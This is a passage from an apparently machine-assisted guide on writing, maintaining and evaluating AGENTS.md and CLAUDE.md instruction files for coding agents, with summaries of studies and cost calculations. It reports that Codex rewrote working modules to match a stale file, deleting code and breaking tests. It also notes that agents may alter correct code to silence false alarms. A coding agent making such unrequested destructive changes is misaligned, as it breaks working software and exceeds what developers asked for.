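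Checks also take effort to build and maintain. Böckeler notes that OpenAI's team spent five months on its tools and rules, and doubts that the work would always be worthwhile for an older codebase, where a new linter may produce too many warnings to handle. Google fixes every existing violation before it makes a check part of the compiler. A smaller team can avoid most of that work by checking only new or changed lines, as Tricorder does.

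Agents have made checks much easier to write. Lopopolo's team had Codex produce its linters, and ContextCov generated 788 checks. But people still have to find the faulty ones. A programmer who sees a false alarm will probably ignore it, but an agent may change correct code to make the message go away.

### When to leave a rule in prose

Schwartz gives the main reasons for automating as many rules as possible. A tool applies a rule every time and in the same way, and enforcing the rule takes hardly any more effort when a company doubles in size. These reasons are at least as strong for agents, which can produce more code than anyone has time to review. Lopopolo adds that rules people might find pedantic become useful with agents, because once the team has encoded them, they apply everywhere at once.

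Sharma treats ambiguity in an instruction file as a defect. ContextCov interprets unclear rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project. Developers who find this too broad have to write down the exception. Google takes nearly the opposite approach and lets a check stop a build only if it produces no effective false positives and concerns correctness, not style. Google's policy is safer for a hook that blocks an agent, at least until the team has tried the check on real work.

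Some rules are vague for good reason. Google's Java guide says it is "very rarely correct" to do nothing after catching an error, which allows for exceptions. Google also asks for small changes but doesn't reject large ones automatically. A fixed size limit would be simple to enforce but often wrong, because the same one-line edit in hundreds of files can be easier to review than twenty lines of complicated logic.

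A rule can be enforced by an automated check if someone could recognise every violation without knowing the rule's purpose. This is true of a ban on a particular import but not of a rule against poor variable names. Many rules can be only partly automated, and a team can split them. The parcel team's linter could reject any function in `core/queries` that catches a database error and returns an empty list or null, with an exception for `suggestAddresses`. The team would leave decisions about whether to handle errors anywhere else to the style guide and the reviewer.

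## Keeping the file true as the code changes

An instruction file describes a project as it was when someone wrote it. The code keeps changing, and nothing forces anyone to update the file. Agents usually follow an outdated rule even when it contradicts code they have just read, so a team needs a way to find lines that are no longer true.

### How a rule goes stale

Suppose a team writes "Use print() for progress messages" in its CLAUDE.md because that is how its code works. A year later, it switches every module to a logging library but forgets to update the line. Because the line described the code but was phrased as an order, nothing in its wording shows that it is now out of date.

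Instruction files become outdated in well-run projects too. Xu and Wu found that after Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the interface library React, a skill still listed version 18 for 13 days. In the Codex repository, an AGENTS.md included an instruction to update a deleted document for 24 days after the deletion.

Treude and Baltes (2026) explain in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* that compilers, tests and CI constantly exercise code, so errors there surface quickly, while people update documentation by hand and often incompletely. They ran DOCER, an existing tool that looks for outdated references in READMEs and wikis, on 612 instruction files from 356 repositories. DOCER flags names that were in the code when the team first committed the instruction file but have since disappeared. It flagged at least one in 23.0% of the repositories,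 though only 1.27% of the 18,048 references it could verify.

The 23.0% figure is rough. One of the researchers checked 50 flagged names by hand and found that 32 were outdated. DOCER also misses names that a team added in later edits, and it can't detect a stale convention like the print rule, because `print` still exists.

Documents for people go stale as well. According to *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), DOCER's original study found outdated references in 28.9% of 918 projects. A programmer using an outdated style guide can notice that it conflicts with the surrounding code, or ask a colleague, but nobody seems to have measured how often people do either. *PEP 8* ranks consistency within a project above consistency with the guide, so a programmer who notices a conflict knows which to follow. Claude Code's documentation covers conflicts between two instruction files but,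 as Xu and Wu point out, not conflicts between a file and the code.

### What agents do with an outdated rule

To measure this, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with outdated instruction files. Each project had three to eight working modules, a passing test suite and a request for a new feature. To build the feature, the agent had to make four or five choices between two conventions, such as print or logging. The existing code used one convention throughout, the file required the other, and the request mentioned neither. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, the code and the file swapped conventions in some projects, so a model's tendency to use logging, for example, couldn't bias the overall result.

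The agents were Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Sol. Each attempted every project four times, twice unchanged and twice with one sentence added to the developer's personal instruction file, for 320 runs in all. The added sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list every inconsistency in the final reply.

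Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex, without | Codex, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
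| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Claude Code's replies show that it had read the code and noticed that it differed from CLAUDE.md. In one reply, it listed four modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as though the code were at fault. But it followed the file less than half the time on how to represent money and how to handle configuration.

Codex did more damage. In 20 runs, a quarter of its runs without the sentence, it rewrote working modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. In one, Codex replaced an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import the enumeration.

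The projects were small and artificial, and the agents ran unsupervised. In an ordinary session, a developer might read Claude Code's remark about the conflict and correct the file, but a developer whose agent behaves like Codex would get no such warning.

### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu attribute the result to a combination of three things: such lines are phrased as commands, they reach the agent as instructions while the code arrives as tool output, and the model is trained to rank instructions above tool output. If they are right, an agent should follow a stale rule even after reading the code that contradicts it, and another instruction should be able to reverse the outcome. Both happened. The emphatic wording that Claude Code puts around the file can't be the main cause, because Codex omits it and followed the file slightly more often.

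The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out another. An agent might follow any explicit statement over a pattern it has to infer from examples, regardless of how it receives either one. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to deliver the same stale rule as tool output, without telling the agent to obey it.

In a similar earlier experiment, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*) put ten engineering rules in a file named STYLE.md, which harnesses don't load automatically, and had existing code break some or all of them. Agents followed the document on every contested decision in all 39 trials, even when the document required the worse practice and the code showed the better one. This seems to count against the explanation based on training, but the tasks seem to have told agents to reread the document, which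 may have led them to treat it as an instruction. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open.

The researchers also measured the harm a wrong document causes. The existing code showed the better practice throughout, and they varied only the document, running ten trials for each version.

| What the agent had | Decisions that used the better practice |
|---|---|
| A correct document | 100% |
| No document | 33% |
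| An outdated document | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. That holds for a file in which every contested rule is wrong, but real files are probably more like the ones Treude and Baltes checked, with a few dead references among many good ones. In those files, a team should delete only the outdated lines. Deleting too much is risky because agents with only the code to go by (the middle row) picked up the better practice a third of the time.

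### When the file is right and the code is wrong

Xu and Wu tested their sentence only where the file was out of date, but often the code is out of date instead. A team may adopt a rule because its old code is bad, and then take months to clean that code up.

In the version of Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment where the document was right, it required amounts of money in whole cents, while the existing code divided them as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. The agents followed the document and avoided the error. With Xu and Wu's sentence in place, they might well have copied the floating-point division. Agents could also copy older modules that don't yet meet a new security rule. Nobody has measured how often the sentence would cause such harm.

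It also applies to every project on the developer's computer, and only for that developer, so it makes most sense for someone who works in many repositories that other people maintain. A team that controls its own file is better off correcting that file.

There are two safer variations, though neither has a test behind it. One is to use only the second half of the sentence, which asks the agent to report inconsistencies and leaves the choice alone. Claude Code already did this nearly every time, so Codex users would gain the most. The other is to state in the rule itself which side is newer. If the parcel-tracking team were halfway through moving its request handlers, it could write:

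> Put new request handlers in `src/handlers`. The ones in `server/routes` are waiting to be moved, so do not copy their location.

An agent that finds twenty handlers in the old folder then has an explanation for them. Whoever moves the last handler should delete the second sentence, which will then be out of date.

### How projects maintain their files

In Zarzycki's census of well-known open-source projects, 81.8% of instruction sets changed after they were created. But *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that teams working in private company repositories never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first committing them.

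The two figures conflict less than they seem to. The census covers popular projects with recent activity and treats each project's root files as one unit. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues counted every rule file, skill and command separately over about 14 months, so a file added in the last week of the study counts as never modified. Company teams may be more neglectful, but we can't tell from these figures.

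An edited file may also contain old lines that nobody has checked. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers change these files in short bursts and add more than they delete. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in mass rewrites, commits that removed at least three quarters of the file. After a rewrite, files grew faster than before.

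Outside these rewrites, the longer an instruction had been in the file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this to forgetting, because a line is easy to add but feels risky to remove once nobody remembers why it is there. Chakrabarti also tested a version of the alternative explanation, that bad rules are deleted early and good ones remain, and it fitted the data worse. The evidence is still only a correlation.

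If Chakrabarti is right, people are least likely to remove the oldest lines, which have had the most time to become false.

### Instructions that agents write

A growing share of this text comes from agents. Claude Code and Codex both have an "/init" command that has the agent inspect a repository and draft its instruction file. Zarzycki looked for traces of where each set of instructions came from:

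| Trace | Share of instruction sets |
|---|---|
| Created in a commit marked as AI-assisted | 17.7% |
| Wording or headings typical of an "/init" command | 15.8% |
| A paragraph that also appears in at least two other owners' files | 3.4% |
| A block that a development tool inserted | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 33.1% |

Some of the inserted blocks are addressed to the model. For example, the development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites, adds a warning that the framework's functions may differ from those in the model's training data.

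Agents also make later edits. In the census, 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched these files had an AI marker. Sharma tracked 52 of the most-starred projects over time. With one unusual project excluded, the share of commits declared as AI-written rose from 6% in the last quarter of 2025 to 22% in October and November 2026. Both counts miss undeclared help, so the true shares are probably higher. Some of the rise could come from more tools labelling their commits.

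Agents therefore write part of their own instructions, but we can learn little from these figures about who decides the rules. A marker on a commit doesn't show which lines the agent wrote, whether a person dictated them or whether anyone reviewed them. The figures also give no evidence that agents loosen rules in their own favour.

Programmers also write their own style guides, but a programmer who adds a rule usually remembers for a while what prompted it, whereas an agent's next session has only the text. Suppose an agent opens one of the parcel team's oldest modules, mistakes its error handling for the house style and writes it into AGENTS.md. Later sessions would receive that guess as an instruction and, judging by Xu and Wu's results, would usually follow it rather than better code elsewhere. Nobody has documented this sequence, but the possibility is a good reason to have a person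 review every change to the file.

Teams evidently want some control here. In the census, 52.7% of repositories have rules about the instruction files themselves.

### Six common faults

Lint leakage is one of six "configuration smells", or signs of a likely problem, that dos Santos and colleagues looked for in 100 popular projects. They found context bloat and init fossilization by counting, and the other four with a language model, whose findings a researcher reviewed.

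| Smell | What it means | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Repeats rules that a linter or formatter can enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | Has 200 lines or more | 42 | Counted |
| Skill leakage | Includes instructions that few tasks need | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Contains rules that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | Has never changed since its first commit | 24 | Counted |
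| Blind reference | Points to a document without explaining what it is for | 16 | 14 |

The study detected at least one smell in 91 of the 100 files but, as with lint leakage, didn't test whether any of these faults makes agents work worse. The 200-line limit comes from Anthropic's advice, for which McMillan's experiment found no support.

Only two of the six, init fossilization and contradictions, bear directly on whether a file is still true. Init fossilization is weak evidence that a file is wrong, since a short file might have been right from the start. But all 24 projects where it was found kept changing their code, two of them with more than 1,500 further commits, so their files are worth checking. Contradictions are stronger evidence, because at least one of the two rules must be wrong. For example, the file for Inkline, a library of interface components, gives two different folders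 for new components. About 13 of the 16 files with a confirmed contradiction also had 200 lines or more, possibly just because longer files have more pairs of rules that can clash.

### A maintenance procedure

The parcel-tracking team gives its AGENTS.md an owner, one named developer who must approve every change to it, whether a person or an agent proposed the change. When the file and the code disagree, the owner decides which is right. The team then agrees on the events that should prompt an edit:

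| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| A change renames, moves or deletes something the file mentions | Correct the file in the same change |
| The team adopts a new convention | Replace the old rule, and mention any code that still follows it |
| An agent reports that the file and the code disagree | The owner corrects one or the other that week |
| A reviewer makes the same correction twice | Consider adding a rule |
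| Three months pass, or the team changes models | Read the whole file and test the doubtful lines |

People will forget the trigger for renamed code, so the team automates what it can. It writes every path in AGENTS.md in backticks and has CI run this script on each proposed change:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
missing=0
while read -r path; do
  if [ ! -e "$path" ]; then
    echo "AGENTS.md mentions $path, which does not exist."
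    missing=1
  fi
done < <(grep -o '`[^` ]*/[^` ]*`' AGENTS.md | tr -d '`' | sort -u)
exit $missing
```

If someone renames `core/queries` to `core/database`, the check fails until they also update the path in the error-handling rule. The check would wrongly reject web addresses and patterns such as `src/**`, so the team keeps those out of backticks.

Running "make -n test" normally prints what "make test" would do without doing it, and fails if the command no longer exists. But a command can exist and still be the wrong one, as "npm test" is in this project. It's safer for CI to run the tests with the exact command AGENTS.md recommends, so that a broken command also breaks the build.

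Neither check covers function names. If somebody renames `suggestAddresses`, the only function that may return an empty list after an error, an agent could "correct" the renamed function and break address suggestions for customers. Treude and Baltes's method can catch the rename. It needs only ordinary Git commands and can run in CI. Because it raises false alarms, it should warn the owner rather than block the change.

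No script can tell that a convention has changed. For that, the team relies on reviewers and on conflicts that agents report.

The owner also needs a test for deleting a rule:

1. If the code or the problem behind the rule no longer exists, delete it.
2. If a formatter, linter or hook now enforces it, delete the line unless the agent needs it before starting work.
3. Otherwise, run a few ordinary tasks with and without the line. If the results look the same, delete it.
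4. Never rely on such a trial for a rule that prevents rare but serious harm. Ten runs without an accidental deployment are compatible with a true rate of about one in four.

Maintainers should try deleting rules one at a time, starting each trial from the file left by the previous deletion. If two rules prevent the same mistake, removing either one alone seems harmless, but removing both brings the mistake back. Ruling out every such overlap would mean testing every combination of rules. Chakrabarti's median file has 39 instructions, which gives about 550 billion (2³⁹) combinations.

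Knowing why a rule exists avoids most of this work, so the team records the reason beside the rule, in an HTML comment that takes up no context in Claude Code:

```markdown
<!-- "npm test" skips the database tests, and a broken query once
     reached customers. Delete this rule when "npm test" runs them all. -->
Run `make test`, not `npm test`.
```

Chakrabarti tested such comments by having models maintain a set of instructions over 51 rounds of feedback, mostly for writing tasks. The set grew to about three times the necessary size without comments, but ended 1.4% too large with them. The resulting work met the hidden requirements equally often in both cases.

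A smaller trial used real instruction files from 11 repositories, along with reasons for the instructions that a model had reconstructed from the projects' histories. A model that could read those reasons deleted 17.1% of the instructions, compared with 6.0% for one that couldn't. Agents using the files it shortened satisfied 44.2% of the requirements, compared with 42.1% for the original files and 37.6% for the files shortened without the reasons. The gain over the original files is small, and AI judges scored the results. Chakrabarti still recommends having a person approve deletions and excluding safety rules from automatic pruning.

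## Judging whether an instruction file improves the work

An agent can follow a correct, up-to-date AGENTS.md and still do no better work than it would without one. Judging the file involves separate questions: whether the agent obeys it, whether the agent completes more tasks, and whether the work costs less or is easier to merge. Suppose the parcel-tracking team tells agents to run `make test` before finishing. If an agent runs the tests on a bug fix that was already right, the instruction doesn't increase the number of bugs fixed. The run takes longer and costs more, but the reviewer no longer has to run the tests before merging.

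Compliance rates measure only whether an agent follows its instructions. Four studies from 2026 looked at completed tasks or costs, but none measured how easy the resulting code was to review and merge.

### Whether agents complete more tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the four studies, with about 4,000 agent runs. Older benchmarks draw on projects that had no instruction files, so the researchers built CTXBENCH, a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such files. Each task comes from a real change to the project. A model wrote the task descriptions and tests, and the researchers inspected them all and corrected the tests for 25 tasks.

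Each agent attempted every task once without an instruction file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file that a model generated using the harness's recommended command. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent's code passed all the tests.

| Agent | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
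| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the average by 2.4 points (p = 0.21), and the model-written files lowered it by 1.8 points (p = 0.37). On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, where only model-written files were available, the average fell by half a point (p = 0.87). None of these differences is statistically significant.

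Working backwards from the p-value, though, gives a plausible range of about −1 to +6 percentage points for the true effect of the developers' files. The top of that range would mean six more completed tasks in every hundred, which a team would welcome.

The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues report the gap as 7%, a relative figure equal to about 4 percentage points. They made four such comparisons, and this result would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

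Accounts of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* disagree about whether instruction files make agents worse, partly because the researchers changed their own summary. In an early abstract, Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that the files "tend to reduce task success rates". In a later one, they reported "no improvement". InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* reported the early figures in March 2026 as a 3% drop with model-written files and a 4% gain with human-written ones. The latest figures show smaller changes in the same directions. Even in the early results, the drop came from model-written files, so people who cite the study against AGENTS.md files in general are overstating its findings.

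### Why the runs cost more

The effect on cost is clearer. On CTXBENCH, the developers' files made every agent more expensive to run.

| Agent | Cost per task, no file | Cost per task, developers' file | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.30 | 13% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.54 | 42% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.19 | 6% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | 15% |

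The average cost increase is 19%. Gloaguen and colleagues describe 19% as the maximum, but their dollar figures show a much larger rise for GPT-5.2. That rise is uncertain because the cost of GPT-5.2's runs varied widely. Model-written files raised costs by an average of 23% on CTXBENCH and 20% on SWE-bench Lite.

Agents spent the extra money largely on following the files' instructions. They ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the project's own tools. When a file mentioned uv, a program for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Ignored instructions therefore can't explain why the files didn't raise the success rate.

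Some of the extra work was useless. GPT-5.1 mini often spent several steps looking for the instruction file and rereading it, although the harness had already put the text in its context. Eight of the 12 developer-written files contained an overview of the codebase, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

It's harder to say whether the additional testing was wasteful. Removing the testing section from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's costs by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in how many tasks it completed. But the benchmarks run their own tests afterwards, so an agent's test run affects the score only if it leads the agent to fix something. A team that merges the code may still want the agent to run tests.

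### When the project has no other documentation

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that model-written files mostly repeat what a project has already documented. To check, they deleted the Markdown files, example code and "docs" folder from each repository and reran the tasks with every agent except Claude Code. The model-written files now raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

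This may explain why some developers report a clear improvement after generating an AGENTS.md. Many small projects have little documentation, so even a generated summary gives the agent new information. However, the researchers deleted the documentation after the model had written its file, so the model could draw on documents that an undocumented project wouldn't have. Such a project might gain less. With only three agents and one attempt at each task, the gain could also be partly luck.

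The result is still another reason to point to existing documents instead of copying them.

### Shorter runs on small changes

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) seems to contradict the finding on cost. The researchers had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 merged changes from 10 repositories, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. They chose only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, and only projects whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose.

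With the file, the median running time fell by 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds. The model's median output, measured in tokens, fell by 16.6%. Both differences were statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the runs became cheaper. Most of the tokens in a coding session are input, because the model repeatedly reads files and command output. Without the file, the median run had about 117,000 input tokens and 2,900 output tokens. With the file, median input rose by 3.4% and average input fell by 9.7%, but neither change was significant. Lulla and colleagues don't report costs in dollars.

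They also didn't measure whether the code was correct. They checked the output for 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a genuine attempt, but ran no tests on it. Finishing 28 seconds sooner doesn't save time overall if a developer then has to repair the agent's work.

A much smaller trial, which Kearns describes, suggests where time savings can come from. The foundation behind AGENTS.md ran one agent five times on a repository with a short AGENTS.md and five times on a copy without one. On the harder task, in two of the five runs without the file, the agent either spent time reorienting itself or ran an unrequested production build. It did neither in the runs with the file. Two runs out of five could easily be chance, but one sentence in an instruction file can prevent a detour like this unnecessary build.

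### Missing knowledge or missing skill

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer agents and looked at why they failed. The tasks were 17 merged changes from three Python projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 of them, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions: with no instruction file, with the project's AGENTS.md in its context throughout, and with a wiki about the project whose pages it could open when needed. Khatri evaluated the 288 runs with each project's own tests.

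| What the agent had | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

For Claude Code, the gap between the first two rows is a single run out of 45. But the experiment was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Khatri calculates that it had a 43% chance of missing a true difference of 30 points, and that detecting a difference of 10 points would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also estimates that the effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but presents these limits as a description of the results, not as proof.

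Khatri examined four failed attempts that nearly passed. In one, the agent built an entire compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, the agent made a program request a new login token after a refusal, when the task called for renewing the token before it expired. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge that an AGENTS.md could have supplied. Repeating two of the near misses 36 times supported this, since the file never turned a failing task into a passing one.

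Four failures is a small sample, and Khatri used each project's general-purpose file. If a team had seen agents make the token mistake, adding a line about it might well help the next time. Khatri leaves open whether such targeted instructions would work.

One line in these files did seem to make a difference. The AGENTS.md for opshin, a compiler for a blockchain language, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the file, and 1.7 times with the wiki. Attempts became about 10 minutes shorter on average, and the code was right just as often. Khatri noticed this pattern afterwards, in only five tasks, and it wasn't statistically significant. Codex took as long as before. The warning is still a convincing explanation, because an agent can't tell from a test command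 how long the tests will take.

### Rebuilding a library from the file alone

Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, studied which parts of an instruction file are most useful. They defined five kinds of content: an overview, descriptions of functions, implementation details (including code style), testing, and steps for rebuilding the program. For each of five tiny Python libraries, a model wrote 31 instruction files, one for every combination of these kinds. An agent then started in a folder that contained only one of the files and had to recreate the library. With two models, this produced 310 libraries.

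Nearly all of the libraries compiled, but only about 13% of those by GPT-5.4 passed all the original tests, and none of the 155 by Gemma 4, a model with downloadable weights, did. GPT-5.4's libraries passed 16.25% of the time when the instruction file included rebuilding steps and 12.5% when it included testing, the next best category. Each category appeared in 80 files, so the gap is 13 libraries against 10. With one attempt per file, that is very weak evidence about which category is better.

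This experiment also differs from ordinary work because the instruction file had to replace the code, while in a real project the agent has the code and the file only has to add to it. Rebuilding steps help when the code is missing, but they are nearly useless for fixing a bug in an existing library. The one result that probably carries over is that adding more kinds of content didn't reliably help. GPT-5.4 had its best success rates with files that covered one, two or three categories, not all five.

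### Why the results differ

On correctness, the studies disagree less than their headlines suggest.

| Study | What the agent had besides the file | Correctness | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | A whole repository | No clear change | 19% higher cost with developers' files |
| Lulla and colleagues | A whole repository | Not measured | 28.6% lower median time |
| Khatri | A whole repository | No clear change | Mostly unchanged |
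| Polandra and colleagues | Nothing | No comparison without a file | Not measured for the rebuilding |

The two studies that compared correctness with and without a file both found no clear change. Findings on efficiency conflict, and several differences in study design could explain why. Lulla and colleagues studied small changes and selected files with particular content, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues included changes of up to 1,973 lines and files as short as 24 words. One team measured time in seconds, and the other measured cost in dollars. An agent can finish sooner while reading just as much text, so both results could be true of the same run.

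Khatri suggests that the two studies differ because each happened to choose tasks whose difficulty could reveal a file's effect for a different agent, but this doesn't reconcile them. Lulla and colleagues didn't measure success, so task difficulty can't explain their result. Khatri also describes the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues as one on Claude models, but two of their four agents ran in Codex. The point about difficulty is still useful to anyone designing a test, because a task that an agent always passes or always fails can't show whether a file helps. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, 6 were borderline for only one of them.

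Detailed task descriptions may also have hidden some of the benefit of instruction files. Both Gloaguen's and Lulla's teams had a model turn each change into a clear, structured request. When Gloaguen's team rewrote SWE-bench tasks this way, success rates rose by about 15 points. A developer who types only "fix the courier page" leaves out much more detail that an instruction file could supply.

### What tests of function can't measure

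A style rule is meant to help whoever works on the code next. Suppose an agent adds a function called `proc2` to the parcel service, against the team's naming rules. The function works and passes every test, so a benchmark would score it the same as a well-named version. But six months later, a colleague spends ten minutes finding out what it does.

Benchmarks measure the tokens an agent uses to read and follow a style rule, but not the time the rule saves later readers, because they discard the code once the tests have run. For the same reason, agents in the SWE-CC benchmark could fix most of the bugs while breaking many of the projects' policies.

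An experiment that scores one change at a time can't detect the cumulative harm of inconsistent code, however many changes it includes. One module that handles dates differently from the rest does little harm, but if fifty agents each write a module using their own method, nobody can change the date format without reading all fifty.

A better experiment would follow the code for longer. Researchers could have agents make twenty changes in a row to two copies of one project, one with the instruction file and one without. They could then give both copies to programmers who hadn't seen either, ask them to add the same new feature, and compare how long it took and how many mistakes they made. None of these four studies did anything like this.

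Gloaguen and colleagues accept part of this argument. They found no general gain in completed tasks from instruction files, but they still recommend them for "specifying non-standard coding practices". They base that recommendation on agents following such instructions, since their tests gave no credit for the practices themselves.

### A cost example

The parcel team wants to know whether its AGENTS.md pays for itself. It makes these assumptions:

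- Agents complete 200 tasks a month, and a person reviews every one.
- A reviewer's time costs $90 an hour, or $1.50 a minute.
- The file adds $0.15 to the cost of each task, as it did for Claude Code on CTXBENCH.
- Someone spends two hours a month maintaining the file, which costs $180.
- Without the file, reviewers have to request a correction that it would have covered in 30% of changes. With it, they do so in 15%.
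- Each of these corrections takes five minutes of a reviewer's time and costs nothing else.
- The agent completes equally many tasks either way.

Only the 15-cent figure comes from a measurement, which used an older model. The other figures are guesses that another team should replace with its own.

The file saves an average of 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 minutes of review per task. If *N* is the number of tasks, *m* the minutes saved per task, *w* the cost of a reviewer's minute, *c* the extra cost of running the agent and *F* the monthly cost of upkeep, the net saving is

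*N* × (*m* × *w* − *c*) − *F* = 200 × (0.75 × $1.50 − $0.15) − $180 = $15 a month

On these assumptions the file barely breaks even. The extra cost of running the agent hardly matters, since 15 cents buys six seconds of a reviewer's time. Upkeep matters much more. It stays the same however often agents use the file, so the result depends heavily on the number of tasks.

| Tasks per month | Review time saved | Extra agent cost | Upkeep | Net result |
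|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $56 | $8 | $180 | −$131 |
| 200 | $225 | $30 | $180 | +$15 |
| 1,000 | $1,125 | $150 | $180 | +$795 |

A short file that needs only half an hour of upkeep a month would save the team $150 at 200 tasks.

If agents do much longer tasks, the file has to save more review time to break even. If a typical run costs $20 and the file adds the same 13%, or $2.60, the break-even saving is about 2 minutes and 20 seconds of review per task, compared with 42 seconds before. Longer tasks also give reviewers more to correct, so the file might well save more time too.

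The calculation leaves out the time that consistent code saves later readers, which may be larger than everything else in the table. It also leaves out the damage from an outdated line.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating and running coding agents, recommends measuring instruction files and maintaining them like any other configuration. Measuring the saving in review time directly would be difficult here. If review times have a standard deviation of about 10 minutes, the team would need roughly 2,800 tasks with the file and 2,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 45-second saving. It would do better to count how many tasks need corrections. Detecting a fall from 30% to 15% would take only about 120 tasks with the file and 120 without it, which this team completes in five or six weeks. The team should choose at random which tasks run without the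 file and not tell the reviewers which ones they are, because reviewers who knew might look harder for mistakes in those tasks.

### Cutting files as models improve

OpenAI's Codex developers deleted their repository's AGENTS.md and other agent guidance at the end of September 2026. In May, *Anatomy of a Production AGENTS.md* (2026) had presented the file as a model for other projects because it "governs how Codex contributes to Codex". Sharma gives no reason for the deletion, and no public explanation from OpenAI is known.

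The developers may have removed the file because the newest models no longer need it, but they might equally have moved the guidance somewhere private or grown tired of maintaining it. Anthropic's Claude Code repository did the opposite, adding a CLAUDE.md between September and November.

Shortly before, OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* had advised developers to revisit their AGENTS.md files, skills and prompts to avoid bloated context. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI Codex 팀이 권하는 GPT-6 Astra 전환 준비* (2026), a Korean summary of the post, gives its examples of instructions that teams add: a line urging the agent to run tests, a ban added because an earlier model acted without permission, or an order to read three documents before editing. These instructions stay in place after the model that needed them is gone. Each one is short, but together they take up space in every request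 and begin to contradict one another.

According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. The team then repeated its internal coding tests and measured no loss, according to 爱范儿's *Opus 5砍掉超80%系统提示词，我们用AI的方式也该变了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic replaced several strict rules, including one against unnecessary comments, with a short instruction to match the comments, naming and habits of the surrounding code.

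This is good evidence that capable models need less general advice. It is weaker evidence about instruction files, because the cut didn't touch CLAUDE.md or skills. A system prompt has to suit every project, so much of it concerns how to program well, which newer models do better. That improvement doesn't give them facts about a particular project, such as that the parcel team's "npm test" skips the database tests.

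Developers who responded to the study by Gloaguen and colleagues made a similar case for keeping the files. One, quoted by InfoQ, argued that the most valuable content is knowledge an agent can't infer, which a team collects slowly by watching agents struggle. This developer expects to find more of that knowledge in companies' private code than in the small public projects the researchers tested. Another had kept a CLAUDE.md for three months and valued it mainly because writing it meant explaining odd patterns that nobody had written down, which helped new colleagues as well as agents. These are opinions, but they concern benefits that the benchmarks weren't designed to measure.

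When the parcel team changes models, it should suspect any line that makes up for a weakness of the old model, such as "think through edge cases before you start". Lines that record a decision, such as which test command to use or which folder may import from which, usually stay useful until the project changes.

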